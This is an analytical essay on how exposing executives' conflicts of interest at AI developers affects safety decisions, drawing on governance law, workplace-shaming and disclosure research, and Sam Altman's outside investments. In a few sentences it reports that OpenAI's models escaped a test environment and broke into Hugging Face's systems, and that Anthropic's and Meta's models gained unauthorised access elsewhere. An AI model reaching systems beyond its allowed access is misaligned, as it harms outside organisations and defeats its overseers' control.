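# Public exposure of conflicts of interest at AI companies and its effect on safety

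## Conflicts of interest at AI companies and how exposing them could affect safety

A conflict of interest is a private interest or second loyalty that could bias a decision a person makes for an organisation, whether or not it does. Several people who run AI companies have such interests because they own parts of other firms, lead businesses that buy from or compete with their AI company, or hold a second job. Some of them also decide, or appoint the people who decide, how long to test a new AI model and whether to release it. Since 2023 journalists, campaigners, litigants and members of Congress have drawn attention to these ties, mainly at the American developers OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). The publicity has embarrassed some people and coincided with changes on some boards, but it is harder to tell whether it has made any company handle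 risk differently.

### The basic terms

The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances in which a secondary interest, such as money, advancement or a favour to a friend, might outweigh a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. The term describes a person's situation rather than their character, so someone can have a conflict even if money has never swayed them. An example of a conflict at OpenAI is that of its president, Greg Brockman, who holds stakes in two startups backed by the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a share of Altman's family fund, as the House Oversight Committee (2026) noted in a letter to Altman.

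A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and either one of its insiders or a business in which an insider has a stake. Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company into which he had put $375 million, and that investment would have been a related-party transaction. *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires companies that file reports with the US securities regulator to describe such deals above $120,000, including proposed ones. It leaves out interests that come only from a seat on the other company's board or from a stake of under ten percent. OpenAI was a private company, and the public learned of the Helion proposal from the press. This was exposure, meaning publicity that a company opposes or did not seek, rather than disclosure, in which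 the company publishes the conflict itself, voluntarily or because the law requires it.

A shared directorship means that one person helps run two organisations. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, launched Sierra, a startup that builds AI chatbots for businesses, in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024). US antitrust law bars a person from serving as an officer or director of two competing corporations above a certain size. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the ban with the Justice Department, says the government does not have to prove that the shared role caused harm.

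Recusal means stepping out of a decision in which one has a conflict. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, also advises the US government's AI testing centre. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in his government role he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The centre therefore loses his judgement on a subject he knows unusually well. Recusal can also help protect a deal from legal challenge. Under the Delaware rules described in Mondaq's *Delaware Amends DGCL Section 144 to Add Safe Harbors*, a deal in which a director has an interest gains this protection if at least two disinterested directors, knowing the facts, approve it in good faith and without gross negligence.

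An independent director is a board member considered to have no job or tie at the company that could compromise their judgement. Whether a director counts as independent depends heavily on who decides. A mid-2026 version of OpenAI's *Our structure* lists every director of the Foundation except Altman as independent, including Taylor.

A fiduciary duty is a director's legal obligation to act with care and to put the organisation's interests before their own. Anthropic's directors have an unusual version of this duty because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. The law gives them wide latitude, since a director meets the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that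 every sensible person would reject. A Delaware court first ruled on this standard in July 2026 and dismissed the claims against the directors, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A conflict of interest matters legally because it can prevent a director from showing that a decision was disinterested.

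### Personal and structural conflicts

A director who owns part of a supplier has a personal conflict of interest, and can resolve it by selling the stake, recusing themselves or resigning. A structural conflict comes from the design of the company. Investors want growth, the mission may require delay, and every director faces pressure from both. Recusal can't resolve a structural conflict because every director would have to step aside.

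Under the Delaware Code, owning stock in a public benefit corporation does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing profit against public benefit, unless it would do so at an ordinary corporation. Directors who profit when a product succeeds can therefore count as disinterested when they weigh the risks of releasing it.

The National Academies distinguish conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two legitimate duties collide and neither clearly comes first. Directors of a public benefit corporation owe something to stockholders, so a choice between revenue and caution looks more like a conflict of obligation. OpenAI is a partial exception. Its 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests on safety and security issues, according to Transformer's *What you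 need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. On those issues, those interests are an improper influence, at least on paper. Financial pressure remains, because the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, so its charitable budget grows with the business. *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (Olson, 2026) described the nonprofit's newer board members as pressing the company harder for investor returns.

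Exposure can do less about structural conflicts of interest than about hidden personal ones. Publicity may shame someone with a hidden stake in a supplier into selling it, but structural conflicts are rarely hidden. Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Journalists cannot reveal what the company has already published, and removing the conflict would mean redesigning the company.

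### Three forms of control

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, and its Safety and Security Committee can delay or halt model releases. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, so most of the directors who are meant to restrain the business also direct it. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), written by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the overlap one of the nonprofit's most significant obstacles to independent oversight. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, votes only on the Foundation's board.

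The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who have no financial stake, choose a majority of the company's board. They leave the running of the company to the directors, so any influence the trustees have over a model release is indirect. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He had also seen no explicit requirement that management leave decisions about dangerous models to the board.

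Under founder control, the founder holds enough votes to decide most disputes, as Musk does at SpaceX, the parent of xAI. The person with the most outside interests may therefore also hold the votes that would settle any complaint about those interests. Anthropic's founders have some control too. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. No founder can therefore direct that share alone.

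### From exposure to a safety decision

For exposure to improve safety, several things have to happen in order. First, someone makes a conflict public. Then someone with the power to penalize the company or block its actions notices and uses that power. The company then changes its governance, such as by having a director resign or adopting a recusal policy for the board. Finally, the company makes a different decision about risk than it otherwise would have. Only this last step is a change in safety conduct, meaning what a developer does about risk, such as testing, delaying or halting a model, adding safeguards and reporting incidents.

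Exposing a conflict of interest can fail to improve safety because the conflict has little to do with it. Altman's stake in Helion bears most directly on how OpenAI spends its money. A stake in an energy company might also make its owner keener on rapid expansion, which could in turn affect model testing, but neither step should be assumed. OpenAI's testing might be the same if Altman sold the stake. Exposure can also reveal too little to act on. OpenAI set up an audit committee to review the conflicts of directors and officers, but the House Oversight Committee understood that the company had disclosed none of the details.

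People who notice a conflict of interest often have no power to correct it, or have powers that don't suit the problem. A congressional committee can demand documents and draft laws, but it cannot order a chief executive to recuse himself. The FTC can order an end to an unlawful shared directorship, but it cannot impose fines under the law that prohibits it. Only stockholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so the $2 million threshold applies to its stockholders. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2% would have been $30 billion of stock.

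A board with the legal power to remove a chief executive may be unable to make the removal last if most of the staff threaten to leave. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes what followed. Within three days, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Investors also pressed for his return. By November 22, Altman was chief executive again, with a reconstituted board.

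Directors are also removed from many decisions about models. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether models are safe to release, the chief executive or a designated substitute makes the final decision, according to Stokel-Walker, although the SSC can intervene. Employees much lower in the company make other important decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain reported that staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". There is no public evidence that the SSC knew. A stricter recusal policy for directors would not obviously have changed what those employees did.

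### What would count as evidence

A resignation is evidence that a tie has ended, but not that anyone tested a model for longer as a result. The FTC once closed an investigation into Google and Apple after a director they shared left Google's board and Google's chief executive left Apple's. The ban on competitors sharing directors requires no proof of harm, so the agency could close the case without establishing whether the ties had ever affected a decision.

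New conflict policies have the same limitation, partly by design. The National Academies argue that such policies should spare institutions from investigating motives case by case, because outsiders can rarely determine a person's motives, and the motives behind institutional decisions are even harder to determine. The policies also serve to maintain public confidence, which a company could regain without changing any of its decisions about risk.

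A dramatic change of leadership is not necessarily about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal from OpenAI and found that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", according to the summary quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). The episode transformed OpenAI's board, but that alone is weak evidence about how the company treated its models before or after.

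Where conduct does change, there remains the problem of attribution: what would the company have done anyway? Christiano's appointment is a good illustration. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had still not named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment, with a non-voting observer's place on the business's board, came the same month. It would be easy to credit the critics. But OpenAI had agreed a year earlier to have such a director in place by late October 2026, so it needed to find someone within weeks regardless. The criticism may have affected the choice of person or the date, or nothing at all. (Earlier criticism may have helped to produce the deadline, which would be a different claim and would need its own evidence.)

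Accidents also make it harder to tell whether exposing a conflict of interest changed a company's safety conduct. In August 2026 OpenAI took steps to slow its model training and promised new safeguards. This was a real change in safety conduct, but the company attributed it to the Hugging Face break-in and to early signs that its next model might have critical hacking abilities. Anyone who credited the change to a conflict exposed that year would have to account for those explanations.

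Timing is useful mainly when it rules out other explanations. It would be the strongest evidence if a company dropped a settled plan soon after a conflict became public, with no new incident or legal deadline in the meantime. Board minutes or messages can be better evidence than timing, because if people discussed the conflict while deciding on a release, the records would link the two directly. Sworn testimony can also reveal decisions that companies keep private. In the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. This is evidence that the committee affected safety conduct, but without public details of when and why it acted, nobody can connect the delays to an exposed conflict.

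Comparing a company whose conflicts of interest were exposed with one whose conflicts were not would help show what would have happened without exposure, but there are few leading developers and the same events affect them all. Anthropic's and Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after someone accidentally left them in insecure test environments. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all now test more carefully, the incidents are the most likely reason. A change at OpenAI alone, after the exposure of a conflict that the other two did not share, would be much stronger evidence that exposure made a difference.

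## What exposure and disclosure have done in other industries

Researchers in other fields have come closer to comparing exposed companies with similar ones that weren't exposed. They have studied American boards, Russian shareholder disputes and thousands of workplace inspections. Their results are fairly encouraging about exposure and mixed about disclosure. But none of these studies tests whether press coverage of a conflict of interest changed a decision about safety. The studies of boards and shareholders measure changes in governance, and the one study that measures safety conduct looks at publicity about safety violations.

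### Press coverage and corporate governance

BusinessWeek published lists of the worst boards in America in 1996, 1997 and 2000. Of the 50 companies it named, 34 took observable steps to improve their governance, according to a summary of research on the lists by Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. The paper, *Managers’ and Investors’ Responses to Media Exposure of Board Ineffectiveness* (Joe, Louis and Robinson, 2009), concluded that the exposure forced companies to take corrective action and made shareholders richer. Individual investors reacted badly to the news, while investment firms behaved as if they expected the companies to fix the problem.

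We can't tell from the 68% response rate how many of these companies would have changed their boards anyway. Boards bad enough to make the list had probably annoyed their large shareholders already. The figure also includes changes in structure, which may not alter what a board decides. *Watchdog or lapdog?*, a study of the media's role in corporate governance, reports that companies make largely symbolic changes to board independence, which protect managers' interests, and that the press still responds favourably. If a new independent director satisfies reporters, a company has little reason to go further.

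Russian companies provide better evidence that the coverage itself has an effect. In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, Zingales describes research with Alexander Dyck and Natalya Volchkova on governance violations between 1999 and 2002. A simple correlation between articles and reversals would overstate the effect of coverage, because outrageous behaviour attracts reporters and would also provoke a reaction without them.

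The researchers therefore looked for something that increased coverage without making the violation worse. They used the portfolio of the Hermitage Fund, an investment fund that sought publicity about companies in which it held shares, so violations at those companies were more likely to reach the newspapers. By comparing violations according to whether the fund held shares in the company, they estimated that one more article in the Financial Times or the Wall Street Journal raised the chance of a reversal by five percentage points.

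This method, which economists call an instrumental variable, depends on the fund having influenced companies only through the press. If Hermitage also won reversals through lawsuits or private pressure, the estimate overstates the effect of press coverage. In the study, coverage was effective only when the behaviour broke a widely accepted norm. Because the fund's lobbying helped determine what newspapers covered, the amount of publicity a company receives is a poor guide to how badly it has behaved.

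### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In January 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, inspected a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia. That April it imposed $73,275 in penalties and issued a press release describing the violations, which included missing guardrails and flexible cords in place of fixed wiring. The local newspaper ran the story the same day. The head of OSHA later called this approach "regulation by shaming". *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) investigates whether the approach made other workplaces safer.

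Johnson compared workplaces with penalties just above and just below OSHA's cutoff for issuing a press release, an approach economists call a regression discontinuity design. Comparing publicised workplaces with all the others would have been misleading, because OSHA publicised the worst offenders. In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably about as dangerous as one with a $39,000 penalty, but it was considerably more likely to appear in the newspaper, so publicity near the cutoff was close to random.

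The design would fail if employers or inspectors could manipulate which side of the threshold a penalty fell on. OSHA had not announced the rule publicly, so employers had little chance to do this. In a 2017 draft of the paper, Johnson found no bunching of penalties on either side of the threshold. Workplaces just above and just below it also had similar inspection histories and were about equally likely to have a union.

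OSHA sent its releases to local newspapers and trade publications, so the most likely readers were people at similar workplaces nearby. Johnson therefore examined what inspectors found in 9,761 inspections over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres.

The regional offices skipped some cases above the threshold and publicised some below it, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. According to the figures in Johnson's appendix, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit near workplaces just above the threshold than near those just below it. If the extra press releases caused that whole difference, a single release prevented 0.40 divided by 0.24, or about 1.7, violations per inspection at neighbouring workplaces, a 73% reduction from the comparison group's average of 2.3.

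Given that number's standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from under a fifth of violations to nearly all of them. The effect also shrank with distance, to about 30% when Johnson included every workplace in the sector within 50 kilometres. In the 2017 draft, workplaces in other sectors didn't improve at any distance.

A subtler problem is that OSHA finds violations only where it inspects, and accidents or complaints prompt many of its inspections. If a press release frightened the most dangerous employers into improving, they would have fewer accidents and therefore fewer inspections, and the remaining sample would look safer than it should. Publicity might also change the sample by encouraging workers to report hazards. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, still described the effect on reporting as an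 open question when they set out to study it.

To deal with this, Johnson repeated the analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. In this sample, a press release cut penalties at neighbouring workplaces by about 43%, compared with 45% in the full sample, though the 43% estimate narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The draft also reports that false thresholds produced no effect, and that before 2009 crossing the $40,000 line had an effect only in the two regions that already used it to decide on press releases.

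This reasonably counts as a change in safety conduct. Inspectors found fewer of the violations most likely to cause severe harm and fewer deliberate or repeated ones, and the improvement was still visible in the third year. Johnson also found fewer occupational injuries, which is better evidence than compliance alone because an employer could in principle satisfy an inspector without making anyone safer.

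Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release, mainly because a press release can influence hundreds of workplaces. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the workplaces they regulated in 2016. According to a 2022 presentation by Johnson, similar workplaces within 50 kilometres of the one named in a press release improved about 75% as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected them all. Both comparisons rely on earlier estimates of how much an inspection improves the inspected workplace.

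Johnson's study is much better evidence that publicity deters others than that it improves the publicised workplace. Inspectors found 1.4 fewer violations on later visits to workplaces just above the threshold, but the sample contained only 468 inspections. When Johnson excluded visits prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference fell to 0.64 and could easily have been chance.

#### Why employers responded

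Where unions were strong, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection at similar workplaces within ten kilometres. Where they were weak, it made no detectable difference. Johnson found the same pattern when comparing states that have "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay dues, with states that don't. Workplaces did not need a union of their own to improve. Johnson argues that this was because employers feared what workers would do with the information, such as demand safer conditions or higher pay.

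This part of the study is less secure than the main result. OSHA's threshold made publicity nearly random, but union strength was not random, and heavily unionised areas differ from others in many ways. Employers may also have used press releases to learn what inspectors were looking for. Johnson doubts this because neighbouring workplaces reduced violations of the rules involved in the original case and violations of other rules by the same number, 0.22 per inspection. Relative to their starting levels, however, violations of the rules in the original case fell by about 25% and other violations by about 15%. I would not rule out some learning, though the large drop in other violations suggests that employers did more than address the kinds of violations that had been publicised.

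News coverage seems to have mattered too. Small newspapers were more likely to report on a press release, and the effect was more than twice as large in areas where the main newspaper was small. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) notes that the decline of unions and local news could make the policy less effective.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

OSHA exposed employers against their wishes. More often, people with conflicts of interest must disclose them, on the theory that listeners can then allow for any bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosure can go wrong.

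Their volunteers were 146 Carnegie Mellon students, according to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, and each acted as either an adviser or an estimator. The adviser examined a jar of coins closely and suggested its value to the estimator, who read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and then guessed. Extracts from the paper in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* show that the six jars held between $10.01 and $27.06.

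Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, so both had the same goal. The other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. In half of the experimental conditions with this conflict, a note directly under the adviser's suggestion disclosed the conflict.

Advisers whose conflict was disclosed exaggerated more, and estimators did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Cain and colleagues suggest that an adviser who has issued a warning may feel entitled to be less scrupulous, which psychologists call moral licensing, or may exaggerate strategically, expecting the listener to discount the advice. Moore said that participants "felt less responsibility to provide unbiased advice, not more". The researchers did not think disclosure would always hurt the people receiving advice, and they acknowledged that their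 experiment was highly stylised.

In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) reproduced the effect and then found a way to reverse it. In their first experiment, 97 advisers learned that a grid of 900 positions contained 409 filled dots. Each advised a partner who could see only nine of the positions. The partner earned $5 for an estimate within ten dots of the true number. The adviser earned $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

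Advisers who did not have to disclose their conflict of interest suggested a number of dots that was 29 too high on average, while those who had to disclose it suggested a number 92 too high. Partners reported trusting advisers less when the conflict was disclosed, but they still overestimated by 100 dots on average, compared with 14 when it was kept secret.

In the second experiment, advisers chose between receiving $5 if their partner's estimate was accurate, which removed the conflict, and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflict, compared with 33% when they knew their partner would learn of the choice. Average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of partners who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%. Advisers who turned down the conflict earned less on average than those who accepted it, and most gave ethical reasons for their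 choice.

The third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added voluntary disclosure. The results were similar:

| Disclosure rule | Advisers who accepted the conflict | Partners within ten dots of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% |
| Mandatory | 16% | 51% |
| Voluntary | 24% | 52% |

Voluntary disclosure may have worked this well because the researchers told partners when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, which rarely happens in ordinary life. Sah and Loewenstein point out that people often fail to notice missing information. They cite films released without advance screenings for critics, which earn more than films with bad reviews.

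The two sets of findings are compatible because the advisers faced different choices. Disclosure made advisers who could not avoid the conflict feel freer to give biased advice, but those who could refuse it were more inclined to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Almost all of the benefit of disclosure came from those refusals. In the third experiment, advisers who kept the conflict exaggerated by 146 dots under mandatory disclosure and 144 without it, so disclosure did not improve their advice.

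Evidence from medicine is more mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises research on laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. In Massachusetts, a disclosure law reduced prescriptions of both branded and generic versions of certain drugs. Because generics fell too, it is hard to conclude that the law simply removed the influence of marketing, and fewer prescriptions are not necessarily better for patients. A federal disclosure law had little effect on average payments, but companies ended up paying more to fewer doctors. In states that posted payments publicly, later payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

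This pattern may mean that disclosure persuades people to give up small conflicts but not the largest ones. The payment data don't show the doctors' reasons, but the pattern gives reason to doubt that disclosure can deal with very valuable conflicts. Participants who refused the conflict in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments gave up only the chance of an extra $5, while Altman had $375 million in Helion.

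### Which conditions AI developers meet

The clearest improvements in these studies came from people who expected publicity and acted first. Employers fixed hazards before a reporter could write about them, and advisers turned down conflicts they would otherwise have had to disclose. The same could happen at the leading AI companies, where executives follow their rivals closely. An executive who saw a competitor embarrassed over an outside investment might sell a similar stake. A structural conflict, such as the pressure to produce returns for investors, can't be removed as easily. Disclosing it could even make matters worse if directors feel that investors and the public have had fair warning, though nobody has tested this effect, known as moral licensing, on the boards of AI companies.

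OSHA's press releases also revealed a threat that most employers had not known about. Leading AI companies already receive constant coverage, so another critical article probably tells them less about their chances of becoming the next target. Because there are so few of these companies, the effect of publicity on them would also be hard to measure. Johnson used 481 groups of workplaces, and the resulting estimate was still quite imprecise. Publicity could have an equally large effect on a handful of AI developers, and researchers might be unable to distinguish it from chance.

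Another difference is that OSHA's inspectors could walk into a plant and check it against written standards. Much of an AI developer's safety work happens inside the company, and people disagree about how much testing is enough. OpenAI's staff saw signs of the Hugging Face break-in before the public heard of it. When a company's conduct is this hard for outsiders to see, it can answer criticism by appointing an independent director, which reporters will notice, without changing its testing.

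The Russian finding about accepted norms suggests that exposure will work better where people agree that the conduct is wrong. Most people think an executive should not steer company money into a personal investment, so publicity has a good chance of stopping such a deal. People agree much less about whether a particular model needs another month of testing, so press coverage could help block a self-interested deal at an AI company without affecting its next release.

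AI researchers have bargaining power, perhaps more than the workers in Johnson's study, because their skills are scarce and rival companies want to hire them. OpenAI's employees used that power when they helped restore Altman in 2023. But factory workers who demand guardrails are protecting themselves, whereas most of the people a dangerous AI model could hurt don't work for its developer. Employees who own shares may also lose money if a release is late. Delaying a model can cost a company far more than installing a guardrail, so it would take much more pressure to make a company accept a delay.

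## Sam Altman's outside investments, 2023 to 2026

Sam Altman's outside investments became public in stages, through a boardroom dispute in 2023 and then through newspaper investigations and a trial in 2026. The effect of each disclosure depends on what OpenAI changed afterward and whether it would have made any change anyway.

Before he ran OpenAI, Altman led the startup funder Y Combinator and used that position to build a personal portfolio of hundreds of startups. The Wall Street Journal examined the portfolio in an April 2026 article, which also ran in Mint as *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*. Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, which paid him a $66,000 salary in 2024, so his wealth depends on these other companies. He has pledged startup shares as collateral for a JPMorgan credit line, which he uses to invest in more startups. Some of the companies in his portfolio have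 signed lucrative deals with OpenAI. Boards of listed companies typically bar top executives from large outside stakes and pay them partly in company stock.

### What the directors knew in 2023

The directors who fired Altman in November 2023 objected in part to how little they knew about his holdings. According to Mint, some felt he had disclosed too little about his startups for them to work out how he might profit from deals he pursued for OpenAI.

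*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported an interview with Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who joined the board in 2021. She accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying outright. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and by her account Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

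The investments were therefore one of several grievances, and probably not the largest. Neither Toner nor the Journal's sources said the directors had caught Altman favouring a startup he owned, but the problem for the directors was that they could not have told if he had.

The public heard almost none of this. The board's statement about Altman's lack of candour did not mention his investments. The directors have only partly explained why they said so little. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that they felt unable to reveal that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had given them some of their most detailed evidence. They also had little to publish about the investments, since their complaint was that they knew too little about them.

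This silence was damaging because other people could undo the dismissal, and they did so within days. Greg Brockman, who chaired the board and had not known of the plan, quit. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, Fortune reported. Good Morning America reported that Microsoft then announced it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. That gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go if they carried out their threat to leave.

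OpenAI's directors used their strongest power and fired Sam Altman without first disclosing his conflict of interest, so employees and investors had to choose between a successful chief executive and an unexplained accusation. A fuller statement would have given employees a reason to hesitate, but it might not have kept Altman out, because they also had their own careers and money to think about.

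### The outside review and the unpublished policy

On December 8, 2023, a special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024 but kept the report itself private, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted.

WilmerHale attributed the old board's decision to fire Altman to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It concluded that the directors had the authority to fire him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they acted quickly and did not warn important stakeholders, conduct a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to respond.

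The committee that commissioned WilmerHale's review belonged to a board formed as part of Altman's return, so it had some reason to want a reassuring answer. But WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons for firing him, which suggests that the directors acted because they thought Altman had not been candid with them. That fits the Journal's account of their worries about his investments, because an executive who doesn't disclose his holdings gives a board grounds for distrust. The published summary contains no finding about the investments, so outsiders can't tell how closely WilmerHale examined them.

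When it announced the results, OpenAI returned Altman to the board and added three new directors. It also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, adopted new governance guidelines and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The company never disclosed the details of the new policy or what its new audit committee found about executives' conflicts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI’s Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026).

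These were real governance changes, and the dispute over Altman's dismissal clearly prompted them. But the conflict policy might require Altman to list every holding, sell the ones that do business with OpenAI and stay out of any deal involving the rest, or it might only require him to leave the room for the final vote. Without the text, investors and the public have to rely on the board's account of how strict the policy is.

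There is no sign that the episode made OpenAI more cautious about its models in the months that followed. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and Hetzner reported that management had not given his team the resources it had promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team. The new conflict policy did not cause these events.

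### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The clearest case of OpenAI ending one of Altman's conflicts soon after it became public concerned his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI announced the fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, using money from Microsoft and other outside partners. Axios reported in February 2024 that Altman, rather than OpenAI, legally owned it. Toner later complained that he had not told the board this while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund.

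A securities filing dated March 29, 2024 showed that Altman had given up control of the OpenAI Startup Fund to Ian Hathaway, one of its investors. Axios had reported Altman's ownership of the fund about six weeks earlier, and the publicity may well have hastened the change. OpenAI had also announced a stronger conflict policy three weeks before the filing, and any competent review would have flagged a company fund that belonged to the chief executive. Either explanation would make the change a governance success. It is very unlikely to have affected safety conduct, because the fund buys stakes in startups and has no role in deciding when OpenAI releases a model.

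### What Helion was worth to Altman

Altman became chairman of Helion, a fusion company, in 2015. In 2021 he contributed $375 million of its $500 million funding round, according to GeekWire. At the 2026 trial he confirmed that he owned roughly a third of the company. Financial disclosures in the case valued his stake at about $1.65 billion in late 2025, or about 30.6% of Helion's most recent valuation at the time, $5.4 billion.

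The round in which Altman wanted OpenAI to invest would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion. OpenAI would have received about 1.4% of the company for its $500 million. The higher valuation would have raised the paper value of Altman's stake from $1.65 billion to about $10.7 billion, a gain of about $9 billion, or $18 for each dollar OpenAI put in.

| Funding round | Helion's valuation | Value of a 30.6% stake |
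|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $5.4 billion | $1.65 billion |
| Proposed, with OpenAI investing | $35 billion | $10.7 billion |
| June 2026, without OpenAI | $15.5 billion | $4.7 billion |

These figures are rough because they ignore the new shares Helion would have issued, which would have slightly reduced Altman's percentage, and because he could not easily have sold so large a stake at the headline price. But they show that the size of OpenAI's investment is a poor measure of the conflict, since Altman stood to gain far more from the price OpenAI agreed to than from the cash it invested.

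The plan unnerved some OpenAI employees who knew of it, according to Mint, and staff considering the request doubted that Helion's technology would work. Helion had said that in 2024 its latest test machine would produce more electricity than it consumed, but it missed that deadline. OpenAI refused to invest. Helion scaled back its plans and in June 2026 raised $465 million in a round led by Thrive Capital, a large investor in OpenAI (Helion, 2026). Even without OpenAI's investment, Helion's valuation had nearly tripled since January 2025 (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*).

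The refusal is the best evidence that some check on Altman worked inside OpenAI. Judging by the two valuations, it cost him around $6 billion on paper. But the Journal did not report who made the decision, or whether Altman's conflict of interest was the deciding factor. Doubts about the technology would have been reason enough to refuse, and OpenAI was also telling employees to cut back on side projects.

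OpenAI did sign a deal giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of electricity from Helion by 2035, equivalent to the output of 25 Hoover Dams. Altman testified that OpenAI had never bought or received any power from the company. The right to buy electricity that doesn't yet exist may cost OpenAI little, but it helps a startup with no revenue persuade investors that it will have customers, and Helion cited the contract while raising money. Altman could therefore benefit from OpenAI's reputation even after OpenAI had declined to invest.

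While the Japanese investment group SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to join Helion's January 2025 funding round, a person familiar with the discussions told the Journal. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. The possible conflict was that Altman asked a favour of an investor whose money OpenAI wanted. A recusal policy at OpenAI would probably not have covered this, because OpenAI had no decision to make about Helion's funding round.

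### What happened before the April article

Altman announced on March 23, 2026, that he was leaving Helion's board, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (Lamba, 2026). He said that OpenAI and Helion were starting to explore working together "at significant scale", that he would keep his financial interest in Helion and that he would recuse himself from negotiations. The Journal published its investigation on April 16, too late to have prompted his departure. By then, OpenAI had also refused the investment and Helion had lowered its fundraising target.

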